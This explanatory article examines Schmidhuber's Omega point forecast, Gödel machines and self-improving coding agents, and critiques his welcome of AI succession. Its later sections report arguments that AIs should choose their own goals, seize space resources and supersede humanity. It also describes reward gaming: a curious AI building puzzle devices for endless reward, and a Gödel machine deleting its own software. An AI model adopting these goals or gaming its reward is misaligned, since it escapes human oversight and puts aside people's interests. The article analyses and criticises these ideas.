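# Jürgen Schmidhuber's Omega point forecast and his optimism about AI succession

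## Schmidhuber and the self-improving machines he expects

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in 1963, is a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks and machine learning since the late 1980s. Since 2003 he has argued that the intervals between major events in history keep getting shorter and will shrink to zero around 2040, a date he calls the Omega point. He expects self-improving AIs to bring about the last of these events, spread beyond Earth and take little interest in people, and he welcomes this.

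His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), which he published with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997. LSTM is a type of recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its signals back into itself and so retains information about earlier input. The first recurrent networks could not learn to use information from much earlier in their input, a problem LSTM overcame. According to Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), LSTMs later formed the core of programs that beat professional players at the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. He has posts at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia.

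In September 2026 he took on a third role, as Chief Scientific Advisor to the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) says he will help guide its new lab for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Schmidhuber wrote his 1987 diploma thesis on the idea, and his forecast depends on machines of this kind.

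### Where the words come from

Schmidhuber takes the name "Omega" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. According to Schmidhuber, Teilhard used it about a century ago for the point where humanity would reach its next level. Schmidhuber borrows little beyond the name and the idea of a threshold.

In *2006*, an outlook for the following 25 years of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) wrote that the phrase "historic singularity" apparently goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in the 1950s, and he credited the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge with popularizing it in the 1990s. People now mostly use "technological singularity" for a point beyond which change is too fast or too strange to foresee. Schmidhuber's use is closer to the mathematical sense, a point where some quantity stops being finite. In 2006 he treated "singularity" and "Omega" as equivalent, but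 by 2022 he preferred "Omega", partly because it sounds a bit like "Oh my God".

### The Gödel machine

In one of the last entries in the 2006 outlook's timeline of history, dated about a decade before Omega, Schmidhuber asks whether practical variants of Gödel machines will start "a runaway evolution of continually self-improving superminds". The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

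*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out the full design. The machine starts with an initial program that has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can use any existing learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, runs alongside it. The software also includes axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources each instruction uses, and what the designer knows about the environment. The axioms also describe the initial program itself. A program can contain its own description, just as a program can print its own source code.

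The axioms also state the goal, in the form of a utility function, a formal statement of what the machine tries to maximise. A typical one is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present time step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the machine's state and surroundings. Searching for proofs also uses up steps, so the machine has to account for the time it spends searching.

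The proof searcher looks for a pair: a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof about it. The proof has to end in a theorem of this form:

u(run *switchprog* now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

When the searcher finds one, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

On the right-hand side of that inequality, "go on searching" includes every better rewrite that the searcher might discover later, so a proof that switching wins also proves that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The theorem is correct but weaker than that phrase suggests. It holds relative to the utility function and the axioms, and if the axioms misdescribe the world, a proved improvement may not be an improvement. The theorem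 also doesn't guarantee that the searcher will ever find a rewrite.

The machine can rewrite its own utility function, but it must evaluate the rewrite using the current one. Suppose a machine earns its reward by proving theorems, and a proposed rewrite would reward it for collecting stamps instead. It would then prove few theorems, so the rewrite scores badly under the current function and the required proof does not exist. A rewrite could pass if it replaced the function with a faster one that ranked all outcomes the same way. The machine therefore tends to keep the goal its designers gave it, whether or not they chose well. Schmidhuber mentions environments where a machine earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever. There it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

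Nobody had built a practical Gödel machine by 2006, partly because of Gödel's other discovery, that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A Gödel machine must skip improvements that it cannot prove to be improvements. This did not trouble Schmidhuber much, because he argued that humans cannot do much in such cases either.

Time is the bigger obstacle. The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of the running time equal to its prior probability. In the simplest scheme, that probability is K^(−l) for a program of l instructions drawn from a language of K instructions. In a language of 16 instructions, a proof-generating program only 20 instructions long gets a share of 16^(−20), so the search may need around 10^24 steps for every step the program itself takes. The usual notation for running time leaves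 out this factor because it stays constant as problems get harder, but it matters on a real computer. In the 2006 outlook, Schmidhuber conceded that such universal methods did not yet yield practical problem solvers, because of their possibly large initial overhead.

Schmidhuber had hoped for faster progress, and his early forecast of the route to self-improving AI was wrong. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the report in which he first put the Omega point around 2040, ends with his confident prediction that the next upheaval in computing, due by 2015 if it came at all, would involve search of the Gödel machine kind. The 2010s brought deep learning instead. In his 2022 history, he describes practical AI as resting on "suboptimal" techniques such as neural networks, with the mathematically optimal machines still infeasible.

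### Agents that test their changes

The name now refers to a family of working programs that don't use proofs. They are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools and instructions and organises its work. Since the scaffold is code, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues hold that most changes cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool looks like an obvious gain for an agent, but it may confuse the agent on another project. Their system therefore tests changes by experiment. It starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts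 at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests this copy, the child, on coding tasks. If the child still works and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even when it scores below its parent, because a mediocre agent may have a descendant that does much better.

After 80 such steps, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two control versions, one without self-improvement and one without the archive, did worse, which is decent evidence that self-improvement and the archive both mattered. The language model was frozen, so all the gain came from the scaffold. The procedure for choosing parents was also fixed, whereas a true Gödel machine could rewrite everything.

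Schmidhuber co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues 2026, first released in 2025), which describes KAUST's successor to the Darwin version. It addresses a weakness in that version, which is that an agent that programs well may produce descendants that don't. Say that agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks but its children solve only 9 of 30, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its children 21 of 30. A has the better score of its own, but B and its children together lead by 26 out of 40 to 15 out of 40, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to create new agents from B. This brings it somewhat closer to the original Gödel machine, in which the value of a rewrite depends on all the later rewrites it makes possible. According to the paper, perfect knowledge of this family score would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine under certain assumptions, but the program has only estimates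 from test results. As the technology news site The Decoder explains, it too changes how the model operates but not what the model knows.

Scores have kept rising. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from comparisons, such as with another agent's attempt at the same task, and raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The versions are harder to compare with one another. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley version on a small subset of SWE-bench, but with a different language model from the one used in the Darwin experiments.

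These programs judge changes to themselves by past results, and in this respect they are closer to the learners Schmidhuber's group built in the 1990s than to the Gödel machine they are named after. Those learners modified themselves and then undid any change that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. In the Gödel machine paper, Schmidhuber called that method theoretically much weaker than proof, because it measures only what has happened so far. The new agents share this weakness. They show that software can make large and useful changes to itself, but it is hard to tell from a test with a maximum score of 100% whether each round of changes makes the next one come faster, as a runaway would require.

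### Artificial curiosity

A self-improving machine still needs something to want. Schmidhuber's answer, which he has developed since 1990, is artificial curiosity: the agent earns a reward whenever its own model of the world gets better. One way to measure this is in bits, by asking how much space the agent needs to store what it has observed:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

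An agent watching a lamp that flashes red or green might at first treat the two colours as equally likely, so a record of 1,000 flashes takes 1,000 bits. If it then notices that the colours alternate, it can store the rule and the first colour in, say, 50 bits, and it earns a reward of 950. If it keeps watching the same lamp, it learns nothing more and earns almost nothing. A lamp that flashes at random is just as unrewarding, because the record takes 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it. The reward is highest for patterns the agent doesn't yet know but can learn, so an agent that maximises it will keep looking for new ones. Schmidhuber explains art and creativity as by-products of the same drive, and later uses it to explain why AIs would leave Earth.

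Schmidhuber expects the AIs that come after Omega to be curious and to invent their own goals. A Gödel machine could do this even though it keeps its utility function, because a designer could make curiosity that function. The machine's interest would move from the lamp to chemistry and then to astronomy, while the formula that rewards it stayed the same.

### The hardware assumption

All of this needs computing power, and Schmidhuber has given two different figures for how fast it gets cheaper. In the 2006 outlook he wrote that hardware had become roughly 1,000 times faster per euro per decade in the 1990s and 2000s, and he assumed that pace would continue. In the 2022 history he wrote that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or a hundred times per decade. Over 25 years, computing power per euro would grow by a factor of about 30 million at the first rate and 100,000 at the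 second.

His own long-run data fit the slower figure better. In 1941 Konrad Zuse's Z3 computer in Berlin performed about one operation per second. By 2021, Schmidhuber estimates, the same money, adjusted for inflation, bought about 10^16 instructions per second. That is a tenfold increase every five years, or a doubling every 18 months. At a thousandfold per decade, the 2021 figure would have been 10^24. But two data points give only an average rate, so they can't show whether prices have recently fallen faster or slower, and the recent pace matters most for a forecast about 2040.

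The correction changes little for the largest machines. Schmidhuber put the supercomputers of 2006 at about 1% of the raw power of a human brain and expected those of 2031 to equal 10,000 brains. At the slower rate, they would equal 1,000. The correction matters more for cheap machines, and his dates for them have moved. In 2006 he expected many computers to have substantially more raw power than a brain by around 2020. In 2022 he wrote that many people predict cheap AIs will match a brain around 2030.

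Schmidhuber estimates that the trend would not reach the theoretical physical limit for a one-kilogram computer, 10^51 operations per second, until around 2200. Growth at a steady rate is exponential, so it never becomes infinite at any date. A tenfold gain every five years makes computing some 6,000 times cheaper between 2021 and 2040, but that gives no reason for the intervals between historical events to shrink to zero in 2040. Schmidhuber takes that date from the spacing of past events.

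## How past events are made to converge on 2040

Schmidhuber first derived the date from the history of computing. His 2003 report starts with the mechanical calculator that Wilhelm Schickard built in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1834–40. Between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing worked out the limits of proof and computation, and Konrad Zuse built the first working programmable computer. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps between these breakthroughs are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, each about half as long as the one before.

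If the gaps go on halving, the next ones last 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their sum is finite:

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50

Each gap covers half of the time still left, so the total after 1990 approaches 50 years but never passes it, and the dates converge on 2040.

The predicted date depends heavily on the assumption that each gap is half as long as the one before. If the last gap was g years and every gap is r times as long as the one before, the remaining gaps add up to g × r/(1 − r). With a last gap of 50 years and r = 0.5, that is 50 years, which puts Omega in 2040. With r = 0.6 it is 75 years, which puts Omega in 2065, and with r = 0.4 it is 33 years, which puts it in 2023. Three gaps are too few to settle the ratio, and the third breakthrough took a decade, from Gödel's paper of 1931 to Zuse's machine of 1941. Counting from the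 paper instead of the machine makes the last gap 59 years and moves Omega to 2049.

The pattern also requires that nothing of equal importance happened between 1941 and 1990. Schmidhuber described those years, when the transistor and the microchip were invented, as a time of "rather predictable, incremental progress". He called the extrapolation a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

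### Forty thousand years in lifetimes

In 2006, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* extended the pattern to all of human history. Schmidhuber measured time in lifetimes of 80 years, an age many people have reached throughout recorded history. He found that the subjects of the major chapters in history books fall about 512, 256, 128 lifetimes and so on before 2040, so event k lies about 80 × 2^k years before Omega, with k running down from 9. In an outlook written the same year, he filled in the row for 2020 and added the one for 2030.

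| Lifetimes before Omega | Years before Omega | Calendar date | What Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Farming, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 5,120 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
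| 16 | 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, printing in Europe |
| 4 | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 80 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |
| 1/4 | 20 | 2020 | Many computers exceed the raw power of a brain |
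| 1/8 | 10 | 2030 | Possible runaway self-improvement |

### Starting from the Big Bang

The latest version closes the *Annotated History* and covers all time since the Big Bang. Schmidhuber repeatedly divides 13.8 billion years by 4 and counts each result back from "2040 or so". The first result, about 3.5 billion years, corresponds to the emergence of life. The next ones correspond to the appearance of mobile, animal-like life (900 million years), mammals (220 million), primates (55 million), hominids (13 million), stone tools (3.5 million), controlled fire (800,000), anatomically modern humans (200,000) and behaviourally modern humans (50,000).

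Counting back from 2040, Schmidhuber next places farming at 13,000 years, a population explosion in the Iron Age at 3,300, guns and rockets in China at 800, and the industrial revolution at 200. At 50 years, around 1990, he places the end of the Cold War, the Web and the start of modern AI. The fifteenth division leaves 13 years, which gives 2027, but he wrote "2030" in 2022 and "2029" in the revision of December 2025. He ties this date to cheap AIs with the power of a human brain.

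Schmidhuber writes that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, and that "only quarters seem to work". Trying several ratios and keeping the best makes a good fit less surprising. The quarters are consistent with the halves he used in 2006, because every second row of that year's table also forms a series of quarters. In *When creative machines overtake man*, a talk transcript in the Kurzweil Library, he builds a series of quarters from human history alone, starting 40,000 years before Omega and moving next to 10,000 years before it.

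The two starting points give conflicting dates. Dividing down from the Big Bang puts each step about 29% further from Omega than the matching row of the table. Farming moves from 10,240 to 13,000 years before Omega, Chinese guns from 640 to 800, and the Web from 40 to 50. Schmidhuber claims errors of roughly 10% for both versions, but no date for the start of farming is within 10% of both 10,240 and 13,000.

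### Why the rate becomes infinite

Both versions lead to the same kind of curve. Suppose one event happens x years before Omega and the next happens qx years before it, where q is 1/2 or 1/4. The gap between them is x − qx, or (1 − q)x. The rate of events is one per gap, so at date t:

rate = 1/((1 − q)x) = C/(Ω − t), where C = 1/(1 − q)

When each event halves the time left until Omega, C is 2. The rate is one event per century when Omega is 200 years away, one per decade when it is 20 years away and one per year when it is 2 years away. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

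Schmidhuber calls the speed-up exponential. The gaps do shrink exponentially from one event to the next, because each is a fixed fraction of the last. Over calendar time, however, the rate of events grows faster than any exponential, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas the doublings in exponential growth all take the same time.

### Testing the dates

Schmidhuber asked readers of the 2006 list to allow an error of "not much more than 10 percent" for each date. Several dates fall within that margin. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 came 83 and 87 years before 2040, close to the 80 in the table. The founding of Athenian democracy, around 508 BC, is less than 1% off its value in the table.

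The Web fits less well, since it came 50 years before 2040 and the table gives 40, an error of 25%. The item in that row closest to 2000 is a mathematical theory of universal AI, which Marcus Hutter developed on one of Schmidhuber's research grants. Schmidhuber wondered whether people in the future would consider it a milestone.

The oldest rows have problems too. In his later timeline, Schmidhuber puts the spread of modern humans at 50,000 years before Omega, 22% earlier than in the table. The bow and arrow are probably much older than he assumed. Archaeologists at Sibudu Cave in South Africa have found stone points about 64,000 years old that they interpret as arrowheads, which would make the bow three times as old as the date in the table implies.

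Even the good matches are weak evidence, because history offers many events to choose from. On a scale where every halving of the time to Omega takes up the same space, error bars of 10% on either side of each date cover 29% of the whole, so an event picked at random has a 29% chance of matching some row. With five candidates for each row, the chance that at least one fits is 82%. Schmidhuber usually lists several events per row, and his row for 1400 stretches from the Mongol Empire of the 13th century to the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution, though an error of 10% would allow only 1336 to 1464.

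The old events also give almost no evidence about when Omega comes. If it came in 3000 instead of 2040, the ten oldest events in the Big Bang version, from the origin of life to farming, would all stay within 10% of their current places in the sequence. The case for 2040 specifically rests on events of the last few centuries, above all those of 1990.

### The historian of 1525

Schmidhuber raised some of the best objections himself. He told readers of the 2006 list to take it with a grain of salt, because he might be finding patterns that fit his wishes and ignoring others. He was born in 1963, he wrote, so he should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040, and he would very much like to witness Omega.

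He then imagined a historian writing in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun 24 years after that. By the same arithmetic as in 2003, the remaining gaps add up to 24 years, so history should have converged around 1540. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil supported his own forecast of a singularity with lists of turning points from various historians. Schmidhuber similarly objects that these historians were all contemporaries, and that people of past ages might have chosen quite different events.

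Schmidhuber suggests that this pattern may have a general cause, which is that people, and the history books of whole societies, give the same amount of memory to intervals that double in length as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago. If only the few most important events from each period are remembered, those events will seem to come faster and faster towards the present, whether or not history is speeding up. He thinks this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who say the end is near.

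This is a serious objection, because the bias would produce the same curve as a real acceleration, except for where it ends. A memory bias makes events converge on the observer's own time, while Schmidhuber's pattern makes them converge on 2040 for everyone. This difference is too small to detect in old events, since farming began 10,240 years before 2040 and 10,206 years before 2006, when he made the list. It should be visible only in recent events. Under the bias, a list made in 2006 should have many milestones in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Schmidhuber's has few.

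That counts slightly in his favour, but he chose the events with 2040 already in mind. People may also need decades to see which events mattered, so any list would include too few recent ones. Another difficulty is that the 1525 historian's false date was still 15 years away. A better test would be to have historians in 2100 make their own lists without seeing his, and check whether their milestones still cluster before 2040.

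### Korotayev's fits

Other people have made similar lists without aiming at 2040. Korotayev (2018) analysed two of them in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Theodore Modis compiled the first in Geneva, and Kurzweil published it in 2005. It has 27 milestones, from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet. The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Modis and Panov worked independently, used no source in common and often chose different events.

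Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by the gap's length in years. He then fitted the curve

rate = C/(t* − t)^β

where t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. If β is 1, the curve is the hyperbola derived above. By least squares, the method that makes the squared errors as small as possible, he found t* = 2029, C = 2.054 and β = 1.003 for the list from Modis and Kurzweil. For Panov's he found 2027, 1.886 and 1.01. The curves account for 99.89% and 99.91% of the variation in the rates.

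These figures are less impressive than they look. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, later fitted the same kind of curve, running backwards, to the slowing sequence of events after the Big Bang. The match was even closer, and he called it "too good". Each event came so long after the previous one that the gap between them was nearly equal to the time since the Big Bang, so his definition of the rate produced the curve.

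He did not extend this criticism to his fits for the lists of Modis and Panov, but much of it applies to them too. If each event left between a fifth and four fifths of the remaining time before t*, the gaps would stray from the curve by a factor of four at most, while the time to t* in Panov's list shrinks by a factor of about 50 million. Almost any list of events that get closer together would fit the curve well over such a large range.

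The fitted dates are also sensitive to the choice of final event. Panov's last gap runs from 1950, his date for the information revolution, to 1991. If he had chosen a final event in 2001, the gap would be 51 years instead of 41, and the same curve would need an end date near 2046 to match it. The independence of the two lists does not rule out a memory bias, because Modis and Panov wrote at almost the same time and could have shared it.

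The lists do not settle Schmidhuber's ratio either. Korotayev estimates that the time to the singularity shrinks to about a third at each step in both lists, though the dates in Modis's list give an average closer to a half. The ratio depends partly on how finely the compiler divides history.

Korotayev takes the acceleration seriously but doesn't expect infinitely fast change. His main reason is a precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population since AD 1 had followed almost the same curve, with an infinite population due on Friday, 13 November 2026. A simplified version of their formula is:

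population in millions = 215,000/(2027 − year)

For 1970 this curve gives 3.8 billion people, close to the true number, but for 2020 it gives 31 billion, about four times the true number. Population growth fell behind the curve in the early 1970s as birth rates declined, and von Foerster's predicted doomsday did not happen when its date came last month.

Korotayev therefore interprets a date like 2027 or 2029 as marking an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He thinks the slowdown in major events has already begun, some decades before the calculated date, as it did for population. The evidence for population is clear, but for technology he relies on studies of slowing scientific and economic growth, all from 2020 or earlier, so they do not cover the rapid progress in AI since then. The population precedent is still a good reason to doubt that a hyperbola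 will continue to its end, however well it fits the past.

### The predictions so far

Schmidhuber's scheme has also produced dated predictions, and the dates of two have passed. He expected an upheaval in computing by 2015, and it came roughly on time, when deep learning took over image and speech recognition around 2012. But it did not come through the universal learning algorithms and Gödel-machine search he had predicted. His later timeline has no entry for this change. It goes straight from 1990 to about 2030, and he credits the roots of modern deep learning to his team's work in 1990–91.

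His entry for 2020, many computers with more raw power than a human brain, is harder to check because nobody knows the brain's power exactly. He estimated that the supercomputers of 2006 had about 1% of it. The fastest of them, IBM's Blue Gene/L, performed about 0.28 million billion operations per second, which puts a brain at roughly 28 million billion. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest in 2020, reached about 440 million billion, or some 16 brains. Only a handful of other machines exceeded the estimate for one brain that year, so he was right about the largest computers but too early in predicting "many".

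The entry for 2030, runaway self-improvement, was always phrased as a question, and that year has not yet arrived. The coding agents named after the Gödel machine already rewrite parts of their own code, but their test scores do not yet show that each improvement speeds up the next.

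## Why he expects AIs to spread into space, and welcomes it

Schmidhuber's forecast goes on past Omega. He expects self-improving AIs to leave Earth, build robot factories across the solar system and then settle the galaxy. He gives the argument most fully in the essay *Falling Walls* (Scientific American, 2017):

1. Curious AIs will set their own goals.
2. They will need matter and energy, and nearly all of both lies away from Earth.
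3. Robots can work in space, which is hostile to people, and robot factories can build copies of themselves.
4. The AIs will therefore spread through the solar system, then the galaxy, and eventually the rest of the reachable universe.

He still lectures on the subject. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026) describes a packed talk he gave at Dani komunikacija, a Croatian communications festival, on self-replicating machines and the fate of the universe.

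### Goals and resources

In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), a talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, he said one reason to let AIs choose their own goals is that they will not become as smart without that freedom. This is still a guess, since the most capable AIs so far are language models, which learned mostly from human writing and from tasks that people set.

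In 2024, Schmidhuber said AIs will leave Earth because they will want to build more and bigger AIs, and will go where the materials are. Curiosity alone would not send them into space. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said AIs would at first find life fascinating, lose interest once they understood it, and then learn most from other AIs. They could do all of that on Earth, and a rainforest offers more to learn than a bare asteroid.

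He is right about the energy. In the 2017 essay he wrote that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius R, and at Earth's distance d the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10)

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. That is still roughly 9,000 times the power humanity uses, so AIs would not soon run out of sunlight on Earth, although they could not take much of it without displacing farms and forests.

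The case for going to the asteroid belt for matter is less obvious, because the whole belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. But the belt's matter is in small bodies with weak gravity, while most of Earth's is too deep underground to reach.

### Factories in the asteroid belt

In a talk at WIRED2016, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The belt has enough matter for a trillion factories of about two million tonnes each, but the schedule is much harder to believe. Going from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings, so if the first started work in 2040, every factory would have to build a complete copy of itself every three months.

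Living cells copy themselves, so physics allows machines that do the same, but nobody has built a self-copying factory, even on Earth. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that a self-replicating system would consist of different robots and probes that could together reproduce the whole set, and that it would need AI far beyond what existed then. Schmidhuber pointed out in 2024 that robots lag far behind software. He said no robot could match a twelve-year-old with a football or come to a house and fix the wiring.

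### Crossing the galaxy

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. A probe would cross it in 10 million years at 1% of the speed of light, the speed assumed in the 2012 paper, and in a million years at 10%. If each 10-light-year flight takes 100 years and is followed by a 100-year stop to build the next probes, the crossing takes two million years instead of one.

In 2016 Schmidhuber said AIs would colonise the galaxy "a few million years" after 2050, which fits these speeds. Futurism's headline put this in the 2050s instead. In the 2017 essay he gave a few hundred thousand years, and he repeated that figure in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, adding that the expansion would start this century. To cross the galaxy in 300,000 years, the AIs would have to average a third of the speed of light, including stops. He expects them to travel as data sent by radio, at the speed of light. But a probe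 has to carry a receiver to each destination first, so radio would speed up only the journeys after the first settlement. He concedes that building the radio network will take considerable time.

In the 2024 talk he extended the forecast to "the rest of the visible universe", but AIs from Earth could not reach most of it. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a signal sent today at light speed could reach only about 5% of the volume astronomers can now see.

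If settling a galaxy is this easy, it is puzzling that nobody has settled ours, a problem known as the Fermi paradox. The Milky Way is more than 10 billion years old, and a civilisation could have spread through all of it in 0.1% of that time. Schmidhuber discussed the puzzle with the podcast host Tim Scarfe in *Jürgen Schmidhuber: How We Will Live with AIs* (Schmidhuber and Scarfe, 2025). According to an outline of the interview on VoiceRank, one idea they considered was that Earth is the first planet to produce an expanding "AI bubble". That would explain why nobody has settled the galaxy, but a flaw in the argument for expansion would explain it too.

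The argument is most likely to be wrong about what the AIs will want. The energy figures and travel times are physics, and the factories are an engineering forecast, but the AIs' motives are a guess. Wanting to build a bigger AI is a good reason to use the solar system, where signals take hours, but it doesn't explain well why they would go further. A reply from the far side of the galaxy would take about 150,000 years, so a colony there would be a separate AI and could hardly help the original one think.

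Schmidhuber could make a better argument from his expectation that many AIs with conflicting goals will compete for survival in what he calls "AI ecologies". Even if only one in a thousand tried to spread into space and succeeded, its copies would eventually outnumber all the AIs that stayed behind, so the forecast would not depend on the goals of most AIs. But competition would favour AIs that copy themselves quickly and seize resources, whether or not they are curious, which makes the outcome harder to welcome.

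### Why he thinks it would be good

Schmidhuber welcomes the future he forecasts. In 2017 he wrote that humans will play no significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, adding, "But that's OK." He asked readers to stop seeing humans as "the crown of creation" and to view civilisation as an important step, though not the last, on the universe's path towards higher complexity. He compared the next step to the origin of life and called it a privilege to witness its beginnings. In 2024 he said he hoped that AI would eventually "make the entire cosmos intelligent".

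Humans survive in the future he describes. In a June 2023 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he described humankind as a potential stepping stone to spacefaring machine life that may have little interest in people. In the 2024 talk, he said people would cope with knowing that smarter beings exist, because they would keep inventing "luxury jobs" that involve other people, as video bloggers have. Some may hope to join the AIs by uploading their minds, but he thinks an uploaded mind would have to change beyond recognition to compete.

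The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton also welcome AI succession. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec looked forward to a "post-biological" age in which "the children of our minds" flourish, and Sutton argues that people should not resist succession even though AIs may "displace us from existence". Schmidhuber is as sure as Sutton that succession is coming, but he expects AIs to leave people behind on Earth instead of displacing them.

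The blog post *Alignment and succession* distinguishes the belief that AIs should steer the future in place of humans from the belief that a universe where only AIs have experiences could be at least as good as a human one. Schmidhuber doesn't have to accept the second belief in full, since he expects people to live on. But nearly everything he values about the far future would happen among AIs, so it matters a great deal whether they experience anything.

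Schmidhuber expects these AIs to be conscious, and in 2024 he repeated his claim that simple conscious machines have existed since 1991. In his design, one neural network chooses actions and another learns to predict their results. Because the agent is always present in its own experience, the predicting network learns to represent the agent too. Schmidhuber says that when the first network uses those predictions to plan, the agent is thinking about itself and is therefore self-aware. This explains how a machine can represent itself, but it doesn't show that the machine feels anything. If he is wrong about machine consciousness, intelligent AIs could spread throughout the galaxy without anything mattering to them.

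### Curiosity and worthless puzzles

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed a form of curiosity as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The AI would earn reward by compressing its observations into fewer bits, and he expected this to lead it to do science and make art. In the question session, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn more reward by building a device that sets it worthless puzzles.

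Suppose the device produces a regular stream of a million bits, such as 010101..., encrypts it with a secret random key of 128 bits, and later reveals the key. Until then the stream looks like noise, and the AI needs a million bits to store it. Afterwards the AI can store the key and the rule in perhaps 500 bits, so it earns a reward of 999,500. The process can then repeat with a new key. Schmidhuber's formula gives no reward for real noise, but it gives the full reward for a regular pattern disguised as noise. The AI could therefore collect such rewards forever without learning anything about the universe.

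An AI with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the device. It could try all 2^128 keys and find the pattern before the device revealed it, which no real machine could do. A designer might instead reward only patterns that the AI did not create. But this would also remove the reward for composing music, and Schmidhuber uses the same formula to explain art.

He could also answer that AIs absorbed in such puzzles would lose out to others in his AI ecologies. That is plausible, but competition would then decide which goals spread, and the moral case for curiosity would no longer support the forecast.

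Yudkowsky (2011) argued more generally in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that no simple design will make a superintelligent AI turn out well, and that a wise approach would start from detailed learning of human values. The paper appeared in a conference volume that Schmidhuber co-edited. *Complexity of value*, an article on the forum LessWrong, supports the point with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which don't seem to reduce to one another. Curiosity covers the knowledge and novelty on that list, and perhaps the beauty, but it leaves out friendship and happiness. The article's argument relies on intuition, as it acknowledges, because a firm conclusion would need a settled theory of what makes something valuable.

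### Succession as an ideal

Other critics reject the ideal of succession itself. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a New York symposium about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, which people from major AI labs attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, asked whether AI might carry consciousness further than humans can. The article argues in response that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good objection to Schmidhuber's appeal to complexity, because a universe can grow more complex without anyone being better off. He could reply that things will have value to the AIs too, but that again depends on whether they are conscious.

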